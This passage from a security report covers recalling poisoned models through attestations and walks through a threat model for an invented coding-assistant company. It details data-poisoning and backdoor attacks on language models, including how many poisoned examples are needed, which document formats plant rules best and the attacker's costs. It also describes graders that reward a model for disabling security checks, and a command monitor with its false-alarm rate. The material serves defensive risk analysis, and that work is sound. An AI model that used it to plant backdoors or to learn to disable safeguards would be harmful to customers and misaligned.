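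They also answer two practical objections, that signing takes too long and that AI tools change too quickly for standards. Their timings show that signing is fast enough to be practical, but don't show the same for proofs of training. To address the second objection, they suggest starting with model hubs, which change less often than training software.

The best reason to keep records is that they make it possible to recall affected models. Maruseac describes using GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that connects attestations, to mark a dataset as bad and list every model that needs retraining. Suppose the comment-filter company discovers the "cf" trigger in one labeler's October batch. If its records show that only versions 2.1 and 2.2 trained on that batch, it can withdraw those two and return to version 2.0 the same day. Without records, it would have to suspect every version since it hired the labeling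 company.

A developer can recall models trained on a bad dataset without having published their manifests, which answers much of the objection that manifests would expose trade secrets. It can keep the full manifest private and publish only the signed root hash, so that it can't quietly rewrite the manifest after an incident. But it has to keep records for every model, including internal experiments, because a search for a bad dataset finds only the models whose records mention it.

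## A threat model worked through for one pipeline

Alder is an invented company that fine-tunes an open-weight model into a coding assistant, which edits files and runs commands on customers' computers. Its suppliers and all figures about the company, including probabilities, costs and losses, are also invented. Figures from real experiments appear with the name of their source.

### Step 1: list the inputs and who can write to them

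Alder first trains the base model on plain documentation text, the same way as pretraining. It then applies supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Input (invented amounts) | Supplier | Who can write to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Base model with 8 billion parameters | A model developer, through a public hub | The developer's staff, anyone with its hub password, people whose text it trained on |
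| Documentation training | 60,000 crawled pages | Several hundred software projects | Project maintainers, and anyone at all on 6,000 of the pages |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50,000 generated examples | A larger model on a hosted service | The model's developer, the hosting company, Alder's prompt writers |
| Preference training | 20,000 comparisons | A labeling vendor | Annotators and their managers |
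| Reinforcement learning | 40 environments | An environment vendor | The vendor's engineers |
| Every stage | Training code, checkpoints, rented machines | A cloud company and many software projects | Alder's four engineers, the cloud operator, authors of installed packages |

### Step 2: mark the trust boundaries

Each row has a boundary where the input comes under Alder's control. The base model crosses it in a single download, which Alder can pin and keep. The generated examples cross it in 50,000 separate replies, and the hosting company could change the model that generates them between any two replies.

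The environments cross one boundary when Alder receives them as files from the vendor, and a second when Alder runs their graders on the rented cluster. A malicious grader could read anything its machine can reach, including checkpoints and passwords. Alder draws the second boundary on its diagram because a list of suppliers would not show it.

### Step 3: name a threat at each boundary

| Boundary | Threat | Access needed | Effect | How Alder might notice |
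| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | A backdoor runs a remote script when a file path contains a certain company's name | Control of the base model's training, or text in its data | An attacker controls a customer's computer | Logs of the assistant's commands |
| Documentation | Comments recommend a package that the attacker owns | An account on documentation sites | The assistant installs the package | A package name that suddenly becomes common |
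| Generated examples | An intruder adds a command that uploads passwords | The hosting company's systems | The assistant steals customers' passwords | A search for upload commands |
| Comparisons | An annotator prefers insecure answers about one product | An ordinary labeling job | Weaker code for that product | A second opinion on the same items |
| Environments | A grader gives full marks when the model turns off a security check | Authorship of one task, or a mistake by its author | The assistant learns to turn off security checks | Reading the highest-scoring attempts |
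| Cluster | A package update copies access keys | Control of the package | Theft of weights and customer data | Blocked network connections |

The base-model threat comes from Hu and colleagues, whose planted command survived clean post-training and didn't show up in capability tests.

In their experiments, documents that stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose mostly worked better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers wrote these documents as changelogs, forum answers and manual pages, which are the kinds of text Alder's crawler collects.

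### Step 4: estimate the exposure

For the crawl, Alder uses the inclusion formula from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. It keeps that study's 71.9 percent for text extraction and substitutes its own invented figures for the other two steps. Outsiders can write on 10 percent of its pages, and its filters keep half of what they receive:

0.10 × 0.719 × 0.50 ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 percent

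That is about 28 times the study's 0.13 percent for general web pages, mainly because Alder chose its sources for their documentation and filters them lightly. An attacker who posts only on open pages avoids the first factor and gets 36 percent of posts through. Placing 1,000 items would take about 2,800 posts, spread over nearly half of the 6,000 open pages. Site owners would probably notice 2,800 posts but could easily miss 50.

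For the comparisons, an annotator who contributes 1 percent controls 200 records. That may not be enough to match an attack cited in *SAFER* (2025), even though it flipped only 0.3 percent of the labels, equivalent to 60 of Alder's records, because that attack selected which labels to flip, while an annotator gets whatever the vendor assigns. An annotator who can change only the choice, not the prompt or the answers, also can't add a trigger. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers this kind of annotator the most realistic attacker.

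Even a much larger attack may have a limited effect. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10 percent of the preference pairs, which would be 2,000 pairs in Alder's dataset. Two models learned to favour the attacker's answer in at least 98.7 percent of cases, but that preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. Alder therefore treats 200 records as enough to bias one narrow topic but probably too few to plant a general backdoor.

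It would be a mistake to apply the 250 documents from pretraining experiments to any of these datasets. The number depends on the behaviour and the training method, as these results show:

| Training | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, up to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 worked, 100 did not |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answering in German after a trigger | 50 to 90 |
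| Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B | Uploading passwords after a certain date | More than 750, often about 1,000 |

The first two rows come from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In the same study, the number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. With 1,000 training examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number from 20 to 90. When the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poisoned examples at the very end had little effect.

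The last row comes from *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) and is the closest match to Alder's generated examples. The researchers trained 161 models with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The number of poisoned examples predicted the backdoor's success better than their share of the data did, but near the threshold, chance decided the outcome. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with nearly identical training losses, yet the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent, so Alder can't rely on the loss curve for a warning.

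An intruder at the hosting company could easily poison 1,000 of the 50,000 examples (2 percent), so Alder's estimate for this threat depends on how likely a break-in is.

### Step 5: rank the threats and test the order

Alder estimates a yearly loss for each threat:

expected loss = chance of attack × (chance missed × harm + cost of undoing)

The chance of attack covers attacks that get past the supplier, and reflects the attacker's cost and past incidents. For environments, it also includes honest mistakes. "Missed" means Alder doesn't notice in time to prevent the harm. Every figure in this table is invented.

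| Threat | Attacker's cost | Chance per year | Chance missed | Harm | Cost of undoing | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cluster | $1,000 | 10% | 50% | $2 million | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Environments | None if accidental | 30% | 50% | $300,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Generated examples | $50,000 | 0.5% | 50% | $5 million | $200,000 | $13,500 |
| Base model | $100,000 | 0.2% | 95% | $5 million | $400,000 | $10,300 |
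| Documentation | $2,000 | 1% | 80% | $500,000 | $300,000 | $7,000 |
| Comparisons | $500 | 2% | 70% | $200,000 | $50,000 | $3,800 |

The cluster comes first because attackers have repeatedly used malicious packages to steal credentials. Environments come second because OpenAI's reviewers rejected most of the tasks in a well-known coding benchmark, which suggests that faulty graders are common. The base model's 0.2 percent is mostly a guess. It reflects the lack of confirmed cases, but there might be cases that victims haven't detected.

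If that guess is ten times too low and the chance is 2 percent, the base model's expected loss is $103,000, which moves it from fourth place to second. Raising the chance for the generated examples tenfold brings their expected loss to $135,000 and puts them first. If the chance for environments is 3 percent instead of 30, they drop from second to fifth.

The ranking is therefore unreliable, except that the cluster stays in the top three if any one of the six yearly probabilities changes tenfold in either direction.

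The dollar figures may be even less reliable. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the harm, than about probabilities. Raising the harm from a backdoored base model tenfold gives an expected loss of $96,000, almost the same as raising its probability does.

### Step 6: spend the budget and record what remains

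Alder has $60,000 a year for controls. If it followed the ranking strictly, it would spend everything on the cluster and the environments, but the ranking is so unstable that Alder also buys a control that works against several of the less certain threats.

| Control | Cost (invented) | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pinned packages, short-lived keys, and no network access except to approved addresses | $20,000 | A package that was malicious when Alder pinned it; the cloud operator |
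| Testing every grader with bad answers and reading the highest-scoring attempts | $15,000 | A flaw that appears only in a rare case |
| A monitor that checks the assistant's commands before they run | $15,000 | Insecure code and bad advice |
| Saved copies and hashes of every input | $5,000 | Anything wrong before Alder received it |
| Searching the generated examples for uploads and reading 200 of them | $3,000 | Traits with no visible sign in the text |
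| A limit of 100 comparisons per annotator | $2,000 | Several annotators working together |

The monitor is worth buying because it can catch a malicious command whether the command came from the base model or the generated examples. Pallakonda and colleagues tested one on 10,007 commands. It caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of the legitimate ones. If a customer's assistant runs 500 commands a day (an invented figure), the monitor would raise about nine false alarms daily, enough to tempt some customers to turn it off. All the malicious commands in the test were the same upload, so the test didn't measure how well the monitor would catch a different attack.

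Reading 200 generated examples takes little effort by comparison. If 1,000 of the 50,000 contain an upload command, the sample has a 98 percent chance of including at least one.

Alder decides against having two more people judge every comparison. At a hypothetical $2 per judgment, the extra judgments would cost $80,000, more than the whole budget, to reduce an expected loss of $3,800.

The team records three accepted risks, each with the reason for accepting it, the person responsible and a review date. The base model may have a backdoor that affects only the code the model writes. An annotator may bias answers about a rarely mentioned product. Any of the four engineers could change the data, the code and the tests, because the team is too small to separate those roles.

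### Step 7: decide when to repeat the analysis

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines threat modelling as part of a system's design and development. Alder has to continue it after release because its suppliers keep changing. According to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, organizations following the standard should also treat major updates as significant changes and reassess their security.

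Most events require Alder to redo only part of the analysis. A new labeling vendor changes one row in each table. A new base model affects more, since every later stage builds on it and the old test results no longer apply. After an incident at a supplier, Alder should compare recent deliveries with its saved copies the same day. Alder depends on the supplier to report the incident in time, so its contracts require prompt reporting, as NCSC New Zealand recommends.

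*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also lists triggers unrelated to suppliers: new research on attacks, changes in the software framework, changes in the law, and evidence that an assumption about how people use the system was wrong. A paper showing that 100 examples can plant an upload command would be enough for Alder to revise step 4. So would a decision to let the assistant send email, because the same backdoor could then do more harm. Alder also repeats the whole analysis every year, since a hosted model can change without announcement.

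### Do such rankings predict what happens?

The method's weak point is the column of yearly chances, which are mostly based on judgment. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) gives three reasons better figures are hard to get: victims underreport incidents, datasets are difficult to compare, and attackers change their behaviour so quickly that the statistics go out of date.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) is the closest test of an expert ranking for AI. It compared the votes of about 29 practitioners with a ranking based on 6,639 labeled incident reports. Agreement was weak, with a weighted kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90 percent interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the experts may have matched the incidents no better than chance.

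This doesn't prove the experts wrong. They ranked prompt injection (hidden instructions in a model's input) first, while it came twelfth in the incident data, perhaps because companies already defend against it. More important for Alder, the incident data couldn't be used to rank data and model poisoning at all, so that entry's place in the final list came entirely from the vote. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the OWASP project, call the expert ranking robust, but their checks mainly show that the order wouldn't change if other models labeled the incidents, and they don't show that the ranking predicts harm.

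*The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, studied 25 people who defend New York City's computer systems and who learned threat modeling in 2017. Over the next 120 days, defences they had designed blocked 541 intrusion attempts. This is good evidence that threat modeling produces useful ideas, but the study had no comparison group and didn't test whether the staff had ranked the threats correctly. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared ranking threats early in the analysis with ranking them at the end, and found no difference in how productively teams found high-priority threats. It didn't check which threats later occurred.

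No study seems to have tested a ranking of training-pipeline threats against later attacks. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) expresses only moderate confidence in threat modeling generally, partly because few threat models have been checked against real incidents. It also warns against having experts validate their own estimates.

Alder can at least measure one column itself. An engineer could secretly add 20 faulty graders to a test batch and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 10, the chance of missing one is probably between 27 and 73 percent. That range is wide, and deliberate attacks may be harder to spot than the engineer's imitations, but the test gives better evidence than Alder's initial figure of 50 percent.
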